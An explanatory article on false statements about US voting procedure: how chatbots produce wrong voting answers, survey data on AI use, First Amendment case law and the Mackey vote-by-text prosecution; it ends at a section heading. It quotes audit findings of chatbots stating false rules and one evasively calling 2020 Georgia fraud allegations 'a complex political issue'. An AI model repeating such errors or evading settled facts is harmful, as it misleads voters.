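# False statements about voting procedures and the accuracy standard for AI assistants

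## What is a falsehood about voting procedure, and how does a chatbot come to state one?

False statements about voting procedure give voters wrong information about when, where or how to vote, or about who may vote. American courts have struck down most laws against lies in political campaigns, but they say that states may punish lies about voting procedure. These falsehoods have also become a problem for the makers of chatbots, because some of the answers chatbots give voters are wrong. "Chatbot" here means an AI assistant that answers questions in conversation, and also covers the AI answers built into search engines. Voters now ask AI questions they once took to a librarian or an election office, such as how to register and where to vote, according to *AI and Elections* (2026), a report by the American democracy organisation States United.

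Anyone can check the statement "You can vote by text message" against a state's election law, and it is false in every state. "This candidate will ruin the economy," by contrast, is a forecast mixed with a judgment, and no election clerk has a document that could prove it true or false.

The first statement concerns a procedural fact, meaning a fact about who may vote, or when, where or how. Examples include a registration deadline, the address of a polling place and the list of ID cards that a poll worker will accept. A procedural falsehood is a false statement of such a fact, whether deliberate or mistaken. The statement about the economy is a political claim, meaning a statement about candidates, parties, policies or the merits of an election system.

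Political claims can be factual, so the distinction between political claims and statements of procedure is not one between opinions and facts. "The senator voted against the farm bill" is as easy to check as an address, but it is a political claim because it is about a candidate. "Mail voting invites fraud" is about voting, but it is also a political claim because it passes judgment on a system. "Your county counts mail ballots that arrive two days late" is a statement of procedure.

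The text-message example comes from a test in January 2024. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported that Meta's model Llama 2 produced the answer that Californians can vote by text. In the same test, an answer from Anthropic's Claude described the allegations of fraud in Georgia's 2020 election as "a complex political issue", although several official reviews had upheld Joe Biden's win. Proof News counted both responses as inaccurate, but only Llama's was a falsehood about voting procedure, since Claude's was an evasive reply about a political claim.

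### Lies, errors and lies to order

The same false statement about voting can be a lie or a mistake. Suppose voters read that they can vote on Wednesday, when the polls close for good on Tuesday night. If a campaign worker who knew the right day sent that message to keep them at home, it is a lie. But if a voter asked a chatbot for the day and it answered Wednesday, nobody lied, because the people who built the system did not want to keep that voter from the polls. The error is more like a misprint on a leaflet. The voter misses the election in both cases, but the law on voting lies punishes people who deceive on purpose and was not written to cover mistakes.

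The AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between Proof News and a laboratory at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, made the same distinction in its report on the January 2024 test. AI Democracy Projects (2024) separates disinformation, which is meant to mislead, from chatbots' many small mistakes, which it describes as "plausible-sounding unverified guesses". The group worried less that one wrong answer would stop a voter than that many half-right, contradictory answers would make people give up. Studies like this one, in which researchers put a fixed set of questions to chatbots and grade the answers against verified facts, are called audits. They measure chatbots' errors, not how many people lie about voting, with or without AI.

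A chatbot can also help a user deceive voters. A user might ask for a friendly, official-sounding text message telling supporters of the other party to vote on Wednesday, when the election is on Tuesday. Better information doesn't prevent this, because a chatbot that knows the correct date can still write the message. Prevention depends on whether the chatbot refuses, so a good score on either accuracy or safety against misuse is no evidence of the other.

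The best-known American case of AI being used to deliberately deceive voters involved a synthetic voice, not a chatbot. In early 2024, New Hampshire voters received a robocall that imitated President Biden and urged them to skip the state's primary. ABC News' *Should you ask AI about voting?* (2026) reported that New Hampshire's secretary of state, David Scanlan, was still mentioning the call more than two years later and telling voters to rely on election officials for accurate information.

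### One question, many correct answers

Whether a statement about voting procedure is true depends on where the voter lives. The US Constitution leaves the times, places and manner of congressional elections to the state legislatures, subject to any rules that Congress makes. Congress has fixed the day of the general election, which in 2026 fell on 3 November. State law sets much of the rest, including the registration deadline, whether a voter needs a reason to vote by mail, and which ID cards count. Counties, or in some states cities and towns, run the election, which includes picking the polling places and hiring the people who staff them.

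The question "What is the registration deadline?" therefore has many correct answers. Even within one state, the answer may depend on whether a person registers by mail, online or at an office. West Virginia's secretary of state, Kris Warner, gave ABC News the example of a voter in Harrison County, West Virginia, who asks a chatbot about Harrison County without naming the state. Seven other states have a Harrison County, among them Texas, Indiana and Mississippi, and the voter may get an answer that is right for one of those. A statement that is true in one place can thus be a procedural falsehood for a voter in another. A chatbot can ask which state the voter means, as a careful clerk would, but it can also pick one of the eight without indicating that it has done so.

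The answers also change over time. Nevada has allowed people to register and vote on the same day since 2019, so a sentence about its registration deadline that was correct in 2018 is now false. District lines move, and a county may close a school that served as a polling place for decades.

*We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, a Washington Post investigation (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), quotes Jevin West, a co-founder of the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public. West said that AI has trouble where information changes rapidly, but that where and when people vote "aren't changing that fast". That is plainly right compared with news or share prices, and it makes errors harder to excuse. The difficulty is that rules change from one election to the next, in one state and not in its neighbour, while every web page that correctly described the old rule can stay online.

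### How a chatbot produces an answer

Every chatbot runs on a language model, a program that a company trains on an enormous body of text to predict what text comes next. Training produces a very large set of numbers that capture patterns in the text, but it does not store an intact copy of a county clerk's page. Training data also ends at a cutoff date, so it lacks any rule that a legislature passed later. Outsiders can seldom tell what the data included. Rafael Batista, who studies the effects of AI on society at Johns Hopkins University, said in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) that the companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models or how they choose the sources an answer draws on.

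The model builds its answer a small piece at a time, and each piece is a likely continuation of the text before it. That continuation is usually true if the training text contained the right rule often and clearly, but it may be false if the training text contained little about a particular county or a great deal about other places with a different rule.

The cutoff date does not explain every error. In the January 2024 test, according to an Associated Press story carried by PBS, four of five chatbots answered that Nevadans could not register in the last weeks before an election, though the state had allowed it for more than four years. A plausible explanation is that the usual American pattern, in which registration closes weeks ahead, is far more common in the training text than Nevada's exception.

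Companies usually let the model pick at random among several likely continuations, so the same question can get different answers. Earlier messages in the conversation also affect the answer. Three researchers, Adam Berinsky, Chara Podimata and Charles Stewart III, are studying how much this matters for elections. Hsu's New York Times report on their work is headlined *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*. The researchers stressed that it was too early for firm conclusions about accuracy or bias.

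Many chatbots now use web retrieval. Before answering, the software runs a live search or queries a database and gives the passages it finds to the model, which composes its answer from them. This gets around the cutoff date, but it also makes the answer depend on what the search finds. For an address in Burke County, Georgia, Schaul and Duncan found that ChatGPT cited myvotega.com, a site that labels much of its content as AI-generated. The site had put the county in the wrong congressional district, and ChatGPT repeated the error. The district determines who may vote in which House race, so this is a mistake about procedure as well as candidates. Kevin Cronin, who runs the site and called himself "just a guy with a laptop," was surprised that ChatGPT had used it and has since corrected the error.

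Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, would prefer tools that draw on a curated and verified database, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026), a story first published by the New York Times. Velez also thinks the existing tools are getting more accurate, and said that a year earlier an ordinary internet search would have been the better choice for voters.

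A chatbot tends to use the same confident tone however it produces an answer. A clerk who is unsure of a deadline may hesitate or look it up, but a chatbot's false statement that "you can vote by text message" reads just like a true sentence about voting by mail. The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that because the answers sound confident and authoritative, users may not take the time to check them. Chatbots often attach a warning or a link to an official site, but in the voter guides that Schaul and Duncan collected, it frequently appeared below a long and partly wrong reply.

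A survey by AP-NORC (2026), a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, found that about half of American adults have little or no confidence that information from chatbots or AI search results is reliable. But general distrust is little help to a voter when nothing in the text marks the one sentence in ten that is false.

### How many people ask

About half of US adults use chatbots, and about four in ten use them to search for information, according to the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Surveys differ on how many ask about elections. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026), also from Pew, puts the share at 8% of adults. Schaul and Duncan cite a survey by the National Conference on Citizenship, a civic organisation, that found 2 in 5. The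 polling firm Change Research found that 15% of voters planned to, according to *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), published by the newsletter caucusai. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 56% of adults say they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so up to 44% do so at least occasionally.

| Survey | Population | What the question covered | Result |
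|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 12–18 October 2026 (Van Green) | 5,273 US adults | Using AI chatbots "for information related to the 2026 elections" | 8% |
| Change Research, 5–10 May 2026 (caucusai) | 1,892 registered voters | Very or somewhat likely to use an AI chatbot "to learn about candidates running for office in 2026" | 15% |
| National Conference on Citizenship, 2026 (Schaul and Duncan) | "Americans"; the Post article gives no sample size | Had used artificial intelligence to look up election information (the Post's paraphrase) | 2 in 5 |
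| Verasight, published April 2026 | 1,000 US adults | Ever using chatbots to inform oneself about politics | up to 44% |
| Pew, 17–23 February 2026 (Gottfried and colleagues) | 5,119 US adults | Reading AI summaries in search results, on any subject | 60% |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the questions. Pew asked about people's use of chatbots at that moment, for one election. The National Conference on Citizenship asked whether people had ever used AI of any sort, if the Post's paraphrase is close. Somebody who typed "when do the polls close" into Google and read the AI summary at the top could truthfully answer no to Pew and yes to the other survey. Verasight's result fits this explanation, since it also comes from a broad question and is near 40%. Change Research asked registered voters six months ahead to predict their own use, and only for information about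 candidates, so its result doesn't show how many people would ask a chatbot for their polling place.

Pew's 8% is the firmest figure for how many people deliberately consult a chatbot about an election, because it rests on a large, randomly recruited panel and a narrow question. But only 3% of the people Pew originally tried to recruit answered the survey, counting refusals and dropouts at every stage. The survey also closed more than two weeks before election day, so it missed the final days, when many people look up where to vote.

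Of that 8%, 76% had looked for candidates' positions and 40% had asked about registration, polling places or voting by mail, according to the local news site Fingerlakes1.com's report on the Pew survey, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). The 40% figure is based on only 427 respondents, with a margin of error of plus or minus 5.7 points. It represents about 3% of all U.S. adults, or roughly eight million people.

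Far more people see AI answers without seeking them out. Six in ten adults say they read AI search summaries. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 59% came across them often or extremely often in August 2026, up from 45% a year before, though part of that rise may only mean that people notice the summaries more. These figures cover searches on every subject. In the Change Research poll, 62% of voters expected to use Google Search to learn about candidates, but caucusai concedes that it is unclear how many political searches bring up an AI summary. The share of adults who get voting rules from AI in any form could therefore be anywhere between about 3% and well over half.

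## Why do US courts treat lies about how to vote differently from political lies?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws that abridge the freedom of speech, and it protects many lies. Governments may still punish perjury, fraud to obtain money, and defamation (false statements that damage someone's reputation). Eugene Volokh, a law professor, reviews these exceptions in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *When Are Lies Constitutionally Protected*. Volokh adds that the Supreme Court has never explained how to distinguish punishable lies from protected ones, and that lies in election campaigns are among the cases it left unclear.

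### The lie about a medal

The Supreme Court's leading case on lies, *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), concerned a military medal rather than voting. Xavier Alvarez falsely claimed to have received the Congressional Medal of Honor, the country's highest military decoration, and the government prosecuted him under the Stolen Valor Act, which made such claims a crime. Six of the nine justices agreed that the Act violated the First Amendment, but they split over why. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for four of them. Lawyers call his opinion a plurality because it had more support than any other on the winning side but fell short of a majority.

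The plurality applied strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test. A law that restricts speech passes only if it serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Kennedy accepted that protecting the medal's integrity was a compelling interest, but the Act restricted more speech than necessary because the government could have published a database of real recipients and let anyone check a claim. That would be counterspeech, which means correcting a falsehood with more speech instead of punishing it. "The remedy for speech that is false is speech that is true," Kennedy wrote. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Alvarez* traces the idea he drew on to a 1927 opinion by Justice Louis Brandeis. Kennedy also feared that if Congress could outlaw this lie simply for being a lie, it could outlaw lies about an "endless list of subjects".

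In the same U.S. Supreme Court decision, Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, preferred a more flexible test called intermediate scrutiny. Under this test, a judge weighs the harm a law does to speech against the good it achieves, and considers whether a milder law would do nearly as well. Breyer warned that laws against false statements about philosophy, religion, history and the like risk suppressing true ones, and often call for strict scrutiny. He thought the danger was lower when a law concerns "easily verifiable" facts outside those subjects. He still voted to strike down the Act because Congress could have written a narrower one.

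The remark about verifiable facts has since become central to the argument for punishing lies about voting, because few facts are easier to verify than when the polls close. But verifiability alone isn't enough to justify punishment. Whether Alvarez had a medal was just as easy to verify, and the Court still struck down the law. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting with two colleagues, thought the Act put no valuable speech at risk. When a justice asked, even Alvarez's lawyer could not name a truthful statement that the Act might deter.

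### Four laws against campaign lies

States have passed laws against election lies since the early twentieth century. *First Amendment Limits on State Laws Targeting Election Misinformation* (Ardia and Ringel, 2022) counted thirty-eight states with laws aimed directly at the content of election speech, though prosecutors had seldom used them. Some older rulings upheld such laws, including rulings in Ohio in 1985 and Michigan in 2000. After *Alvarez*, four courts in turn ruled against such laws.

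Minnesota had made it a crime to spread knowingly false claims in order to promote or defeat a ballot question. In *281 Care Committee v. Arneson* (2014), the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, applied strict scrutiny and struck the law down. The judges thought the other side in a ballot campaign could adequately answer false claims itself. They also objected that anybody could file a complaint, which let a campaign use the law to damage its rivals shortly before a vote. Their third objection was that the law treated a false advertisement differently from an editorial with the same false content, which made little sense if the aim was to protect voters from falsehood. Judge David Stras drew on all three objections in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison* (2026), when the same court considered a law on lies about voting.

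The Massachusetts law banned false statements designed to help or hurt a candidate, or to affect the vote on a ballot question. After a political action committee, a group that raises and spends money on elections, published brochures against a state representative, the representative filed a criminal complaint against the committee's chairwoman. The state argued that its law merely punished fraud and defamation, but its highest court disagreed in *Commonwealth v. Lucas* (2015). As Ardia and Ringel explain, most fraud laws cover only material lies, meaning lies important enough to affect a decision, and a candidate can win a defamation case only by showing that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. The Massachusetts law had neither requirement. Here too, anyone could start a case, and the court feared that the prospect of a criminal investigation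 would silence people even without a conviction.

Susan B. Anthony List, an anti-abortion group, claimed that Representative Steve Driehaus had backed taxpayer-funded abortion by voting for the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. Driehaus complained to the Ohio Elections Commission under a state law against false statements about a candidate's voting record. In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2016), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the law because it covered trivial falsehoods as well as important ones, the commission had no good way to screen out frivolous complaints, and a speaker might have to wait until after the election for a verdict.

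North Carolina banned false "derogatory reports" about candidates. In *Grimmett v. Freeman* (2023), the Fourth Circuit blocked the law at an early stage of the case because its wording let prosecutors charge someone over a true statement if the speaker had not cared whether it was true. The court also objected that the law singled out criticism of candidates and did not cover other campaign lies. Volokh's brief in a later case, which he posted at Reason as *Amicus Brief Related to the Mackey "Vote-by-Text" Meme Prosecution*, relies on the first objection.

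All four laws dealt with political claims, but many of the judges' objections were to how the laws worked. Political rivals could file complaints, the procedures were slow, and the laws did not require that the lie matter. A badly written law against voting lies could have the same faults. Courts have also upheld some laws about candidates, such as bans on falsely claiming a party's endorsement or falsely claiming to be the incumbent, according to the same brief, part of which Volokh reprinted in Reason's *VP Candidate Tim Walz on "There's No Guarantee to Free Speech"*. Those bans cover only a few kinds of lies, which anyone can check.

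### A footnote about a button

The Supreme Court touched on lies about voting procedure in 2018, in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky*. The case concerned a Minnesota ban on wearing political badges, buttons or other insignia inside a polling place. In 2010 Andrew Cilek, who ran the Minnesota Voters Alliance, went to vote in a T-shirt with a Tea Party logo and a button that read "Please I. D. Me". Election workers turned him away twice, then took down his name and address and let him vote. The Court ruled 7 to 2 that the ban was unconstitutional because the state could not say consistently what counted as "political".

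Minnesota did not require voters to show identification, and the state's lawyers argued that the buttons would confuse people about this. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in a footnote, reproduced by FindLaw, that Minnesota could ban messages "intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures". He still rejected the lawyers' argument, because a ban on political messages was the wrong way to stop misleading ones.

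The button is hard to classify under the footnote's distinction. Cilek presumably meant it as a political claim that election workers should check voters' identities, but a voter in the queue who had left their driving licence at home might have thought identification was required.

The footnote is a side remark, not part of the court's holding, which decides the case and binds lower courts. The case was also about a polling place, which is government property reserved for voting, where a restriction on speech only has to be reasonable. In a newspaper or on social media, a restriction on political speech normally has to pass strict scrutiny. Roberts did not say whether a ban on misleading voters would pass it.

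Officials in Minnesota have nonetheless treated the sentence as settled law. When the Minnesota Voters Alliance challenged a newer statute, the Anoka County Attorney (2023) told the judge that the Supreme Court had "held" that states may ban these messages. The Minnesota Attorney General called the sentence an "explicit instruction" in *Defendant Ellison's Reply in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2023). Both descriptions overstate it. Volokh is more careful in the brief in Reason, where he concedes the polling-place setting but replies that the Court "did not expressly include any such limitation" in the sentence. He is correct, and the interest Roberts described exists outside polling places too, since a voter who stays home because of a lie loses as much as one who turns back at the door. Still, the lack of a stated limit is weak support for a power to punish speech everywhere.

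The Eighth Circuit considered the footnote in August 2026, in the Alliance's second case. Within 60 days of an election, the newer law banned people from spreading information they knew to be materially false with the intent to keep someone else from voting. It expressly covered the time, place and manner of an election and the question of who may vote. The Alliance wanted to keep saying that people with felony convictions can't vote until they finish their whole sentence, including supervised release. A Minnesota statute lets them vote as soon as they leave prison, but the Alliance believes the state constitution does not.

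Stras wrote for the court that the footnote lets a state ban intentionally misleading messages "when doing so is consistent with the First Amendment". On that reading it creates no exception, because a state may always do what the Constitution allows. Anoka County asked the judges to apply Breyer's flexible test, but they refused, reasoning that neither *Alvarez* opinion is binding on its own and that false political speech gets strict scrutiny in any case. Stras also found no long tradition of punishing lies about voting comparable to the traditions behind fraud and defamation laws. The statute failed strict scrutiny, and the court ordered a preliminary injunction that protects the Alliance and its members while the case continues. The law remains in force against other people, but the decision binds federal trial judges in seven states, who can no longer treat the footnote as automatic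 permission for laws like Minnesota's.

### Five reasons for a separate rule

Roberts did not explain the footnote, but Volokh and others have since offered five basic reasons for it. Each distinguishes a statement like "You can vote by text message" from one like "This candidate will ruin the economy".

| Reason | "You can vote by text message" | "This candidate will ruin the economy" |
|---|---|---|
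| A court can check the fact | Yes, against state election law | No |
| Officials have little room for partisan enforcement | A prosecutor must show what the law says and what the speaker knew | Whoever holds office would decide which forecasts are false |
| The harm is a lost vote | A voter who believes it may never cast a valid ballot | A voter who believes it still votes, and the ballot counts |
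| Counterspeech comes too late | Often true, if the message spreads in the last days | Seldom true, since opponents can reply throughout the campaign |
| A ban chills little of value | Hardly anyone has a good reason to say it, knowing it is false | A ban would silence ordinary criticism of candidates |

These two statements are easy to classify, but others are harder. Volokh admits in Reason that the distinction is "not completely sharp", and gives an example from *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the 1964 case in which the Supreme Court made it hard for public officials to win libel suits. An advertisement in the newspaper said the police had arrested Martin Luther King Jr. seven times, when the real number was four. Anyone could have checked that, but the Court still protected the newspaper. Some voting rules, by contrast, are hard to check. In the Minnesota case, the statute and the constitution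 arguably conflicted on felons' voting rights, so the Eighth Circuit treated both sides' positions as opinions.

Partisan enforcement is a real danger in the United States because many prosecutors are elected politicians. Breyer pointed out in *Alvarez* that prosecuting a political lie could change the result of an election. The text-message claim leaves a prosecutor little to interpret, but the prosecutor still chooses whom to charge and could go after only the other party's liars. A law's wording can also favor one side. Minnesota's law covered lies that keep eligible people from voting but not lies that encourage ineligible people to vote, so, as Stras observed, the Alliance could have run an advertisement telling 16-year-olds that they could vote. The law also let any injured person sue, which gave political rivals a way to use it against each other. A similar provision had helped lead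 a court to strike down the state's ballot-question law in 2014.

Of the five reasons, the lost vote best explains why voting lies seem different in kind. People who believe a smear and vote accordingly have still taken part in the election, while people tricked into trying to vote by text have not, and they can't try again once the polls close. Every democracy accepts that campaigns win some votes with bad arguments. A federal trial judge in New York drew much the same distinction, between speech about what is on the ballot and speech about access to the ballot, according to Georgetown Law's *Regulation of False, Misleading, or Intimidating Speech About Elections*.

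The plurality in *Alvarez* said that laws against lies usually require some "legally cognizable" harm, one that a court can recognise and remedy. Volokh argues that voting lies cause such harm if they deceive someone. This condition was a problem for Minnesota's law, which punished the attempt to mislead, whether or not it fooled anybody. Fraud, by contrast, requires that someone relied on the lie and suffered for it. Stras accepted that misleading voters "can inflict serious harm", but pointed out that fake medals also do harm, and that this had not saved the Stolen Valor Act. A state could require proof that someone relied on the lie, but prosecutors would then have to find a voter who believed the message and lost a vote because of it, which would make most cases very hard to bring.

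The argument about timing depends a good deal on whether officials can contact the audience. A lie that spreads the night before an election may reach thousands of people whom officials can't identify, let alone correct. According to the First Amendment Coalition's *Federal court*, the New York judge in the case over Douglass Mackey's posts about voting by text thought that more speech could not undo the damage. An appeals court later reversed Mackey's conviction. Minnesota, by contrast, has contact details for every felon under supervision, and Stras suggested that the state could simply have called, texted or emailed them about their rights.

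Lateness isn't unique to voting lies either, because a smear about a candidate can also appear the evening before an election. Prosecution is also slower than any correction. Mackey posted before the 2016 election and was sentenced in October 2023. Punishment may deter future lies, but it doesn't help voters who have already lost their vote.

The remaining concern is the chilling effect, in which people keep quiet about things they have every right to say because they fear a charge. Some people say false things about voting as a joke, such as telling the other party's supporters that their election day is Wednesday, and Volokh would exempt humour, parody and hyperbole. Honest mistakes are more common. The usual protection for them is a knowledge requirement, which means a speaker can be punished only if he or she knew the statement was false or, under some laws, was reckless about it. At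 least on paper, a law with this requirement would not punish a volunteer who misreads a deadline.

The Minnesota case gives reason to doubt how well a knowledge requirement protects speakers in practice. The state's law had one, and the Alliance seems to have believed what it was saying, which should have shielded it from liability. Anoka County still responded to the Alliance's lawsuit by seeking damages and a court order to stop the statements. The group's members kept speaking, but told the court of their "trepidation".

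### The case for a narrow law

Richard Hasen, an election-law scholar at the University of California, Los Angeles, has argued for years that laws against lies about voting can be constitutional if they are narrow. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Drawing the Line Between False Election Speech and False Campaign Speech*, Hasen distinguishes false election speech, which is about when, where and how people vote, from false campaign speech, which covers everything else people lie about in a campaign, such as whether a candidate's opponent voted to raise taxes. Hasen reads *Alvarez* as nearly unanimous that lies about political or historical facts deserve strong protection. Soon after the ruling, according to the Election Law Blog's *A Constitutional Right to Lie in Campaigns and Elections?*, Hasen predicted that it would make courts reconsider laws against campaign lies. The four decisions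 later confirmed this prediction.

A law that covers only false statements about voting procedures avoids most of this trouble because it doesn't restrict claims about candidates or policies. It must also punish only intentional lies. In support, Hasen (2024), in *Michigan Supreme Court, in Case Against Burkman and Wohl*, cited the *Mansky* footnote and a new ruling in which Michigan's highest court accepted that a state may punish intentional lies about voting.

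Volokh takes nearly the same position, with more misgivings. The brief in Reason says that the First Amendment "likely tolerates" clear, narrow bans on knowing lies about the time, place or procedure of voting. Congress has debated such a ban several times but never passed one, so Volokh opposed punishing Mackey under a general civil-rights law from 1870 that was written against the Ku Klux Klan. He argued that if that law covered any speech that makes voting less likely, it would also cover true news stories about why many Americans don't vote, and even lopsided opinion polls, which research has linked to lower turnout.

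Hasen's definition covers when, where and how people vote, while Volokh's, in Reason, also covers who may vote. This difference matters because Minnesota's law ran into trouble over eligibility. Lies about eligibility can do as much harm as lies about dates, but eligibility sometimes depends on a contested reading of a state constitution, which a polling date seldom does.

A ban on voting lies also appeals to people who worry less than Volokh does about state power. *Speech Is Free* (2025), an article in a Harvard law journal, compares the United States with Canada and defends a ban on "patent falsehoods" that aim to disenfranchise eligible voters. It says courts in the two countries would treat such a ban differently, and it links this to a deeper disagreement between Canada's egalitarian approach to election law and the more libertarian American one.

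Thirteen states already ban false statements about voting requirements or procedures, according to a count by Ardia and Ringel that Reason quotes. The laws vary widely. Hawaii's covers the time, place or manner of an election, while Connecticut's and Rhode Island's cover false instructions for using a voting machine. Ardia and Ringel expect courts to be more likely to uphold laws against speech that harms the election process than other laws against election lies. They are much more doubtful about any law that punishes people regardless of what they knew or intended.

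Minnesota's law met most of these conditions. It required knowledge and intent and applied for only 60 days. In 2024 federal trial judge Nancy Brasel found it "narrowly drawn", Alpha News reported. Hasen (2024) wrote in *Federal Court Rejects Facial Challenge to Minnesota Law Barring Material False Statements* that the decision "seems right", given that the Alliance had challenged the law as a whole rather than its use against particular statements. Two years later the Eighth Circuit ruled on the Alliance's own statements and reached the opposite result.

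The Eighth Circuit's objections roughly indicate how a state could write a new law. The state could leave out eligibility questions on which the law is in real dispute, let only public prosecutors bring cases, and cover lies that draw ineligible people to the polls as well as lies that keep eligible people away. It could also require proof that somebody relied on the lie, though this would lead to very few convictions. The court's preference for counterspeech is harder to satisfy by redrafting. The state's best answer would be to limit the law to the last few days before the polls close, when a correction may not reach voters in time.

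## How clear has the line proved in real cases?

Supporters of narrow laws against voting lies hope for a bright line, a rule that depends on one easily checked feature of a case and leaves little to judgment. A judge would compare the defendant's statement with the voting rule and see at once whether the statement was false. Prosecutors have seldom tested this. The two fullest tests involved images on Twitter in 2016 and recorded phone calls to Detroit in 2020. Both cases lasted more than four years after the first charges, and the judges spent little of that time on what the voting rules were.

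### Voting by text

Douglass Mackey posted on Twitter as Ricky Vaughn and had about 51,000 followers by September 2016. On 1 November, a week before the presidential election, he tweeted an image inviting Hillary Clinton's supporters to vote by texting "Hillary" to 59925. Shortly after midnight he tweeted a similar image in Spanish, and on 2 November he reposted a third from another user. The fullest account is in *United States v. Mackey* (2025), in which the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, threw out his conviction.

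This looked like an easy case for a law on voting lies. The claim was about how to vote, it was false in every state, it appeared in the last week of the campaign, and Mackey knew it was false. The first image also carried fine print falsely stating that the Clinton campaign had paid for it.

About 5,000 people texted "Hillary" to the number. The campaign had already seen similar images on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and on 29 October it contacted the company behind its text-messaging software. By 2 November the firm that controlled the number had set up an automatic reply saying that the advertisements had nothing to do with the campaign. About 98% of the people who texted received this reply, and roughly 100 did not. Prosecutors presented no evidence that Mackey's tweets had tricked anyone into not voting.

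The automatic reply complicates the argument that counterspeech comes too late for lies about voting. It reached most people right after they had followed the false instructions, days before the polls closed. But it worked only because the trick required people to text a number that a company controlled. An automatic reply couldn't reach people who were told that the election is on Wednesday, because they would have no reason to contact anyone.

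Federal prosecutors charged Mackey in January 2021 under section 241 of the federal criminal code, an 1870 civil-rights law that makes it a crime for two or more people to conspire to "injure, oppress, threaten, or intimidate" anyone in the exercise of a constitutional right. No better statute was available. Volokh's brief in Reason quotes a 2017 manual on election crimes in which the Justice Department conceded that "there is no federal criminal statute that directly prohibits" giving the public false information about matters such as the date of an election or the voting hours. The brief supported Mackey, while Hasen recalled on the Election Law Blog that he had filed one on the government's side.

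Prosecutors charged Mackey under section 241, a conspiracy law, so they had to prove that he had agreed with someone else to deprive people of their votes, but not that anyone had actually lost a vote. Both sides accepted that a person acting alone would not violate section 241 by posting the images, whatever that person intended.

### The satire defence

Mackey's lawyers argued that the images were satire, which the First Amendment protects. In early 2023, Judge Nicholas Garaufis refused to dismiss the case on that ground. *United States v. Mackey*, a comment in the Harvard Law Review, explains that Garaufis saw the posts as speech about how elections work, not as highly protected political speech. He therefore applied the flexible test from Breyer's opinion in *Alvarez*, which the Eighth Circuit refused to use for Minnesota's law three years later. He added that the prosecution would survive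 even strict scrutiny, because lies like these could count as fraud. He left the question of satire to the jury and wrote that Mackey "must be acquitted" if the jurors found that the tweets were satire.

A different judge, Ann Donnelly, ran the trial that March. Mackey testified that he had expected people to realise that voting from home was impossible. He said he had hoped to annoy the media and the Clinton campaign and to distract the campaign from its message. On the third day of deliberations the jurors told Donnelly they could not reach a unanimous verdict. She asked them to keep trying, and on 31 March they convicted him. In October she sentenced him to seven months in prison.

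The Harvard Law Review comment, published before the appeal, called the prosecution a poor decision. It objected mainly that Donnelly's jury instructions did not address satire. It compared the images to a crude parody of the minister Jerry Falwell in *Hustler* magazine, which the Supreme Court protected in 1988 after a jury found that nobody could reasonably take it for fact. The comment also doubted that a meme, a joke image that people copy, alter and share, was a suitable basis for a conspiracy charge, because political memes are usually a group effort and people who make a tasteless one with friends before an election could be charged years later.

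Donnelly told the jurors to consider whether Mackey meant to further the conspiracy's criminal aim. A juror who thought he was only joking should therefore have acquitted him. But the instructions left out the test in the Falwell case, which depends on how a reasonable reader would understand the words. The 5,000 texts suggest that some readers took the images seriously. Others may have texted out of curiosity, and many of the senders may never have seen Mackey's posts, since similar images were circulating widely.

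The satire defence also shows a gap in the knowledge requirement, since someone joking knows that the statement is false. To protect jokes, a law must also require that the speaker meant to mislead voters.

### No proof of an agreement

On 9 July 2025 the Second Circuit reversed Mackey's conviction and ordered an acquittal. Chief Judge Debra Ann Livingston wrote that the prosecutors had failed to prove that he joined a conspiracy.

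The prosecutors' evidence came mostly from private Twitter groups, especially one called the War Room. Its members had discussed how to make voting by tweet or text look believable, and one worried that Trump supporters might fall for it too and stay home. But only twelve messages concerned the scheme, in a group that received more than 600 a day, and ten of the twelve appeared within 20 minutes of one another. Mackey had posted nothing in the War Room for two weeks before his tweets, and prosecutors had no direct evidence that he had read any of the twelve messages. He had left two other groups in early October, before their members discussed the idea in any depth.

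A War Room member who used the name Microchip pleaded guilty and testified to "kind of like a silent agreement" among the members. Microchip did not claim to have ever met or spoken to Mackey. Mackey said he had found his first two images on 4chan, and prosecutors did not dispute this, so he could have had the idea without help from the War Room.

Livingston compared the case to one from 1960 about suspected Mafia members who had gathered in Apalachin, New York, and then gave innocent explanations for being there. The same court had found too little evidence that they agreed to lie, because each man could have decided for himself that it was wiser to hide the truth. Mackey's tweets also departed from the War Room's plan, which was to present voting by text as open only to Clinton supporters. His tweets did not mention this restriction, and they appeared beside his profile picture of a man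 in a "Make America Great Again" cap.

In the decision, Livingston assumed for the sake of argument that section 241 covers a conspiracy to deceive voters, and she did not rule on whether the First Amendment would allow such a prosecution. Garaufis's ruling is still the most detailed defence of one, but a trial judge's opinion does not bind other courts.

Livingston pointed out that some people may have shared the images as satire, while others may have believed them and wanted to spread the word. The same false image can therefore be a lie, a joke or an honest mistake, depending on why someone shares it. Nobody at the trial needed evidence that Americans can't vote by text, but it was hard to prove what Mackey knew, what he wanted and whom he had agreed with.

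### Police, debts and vaccines

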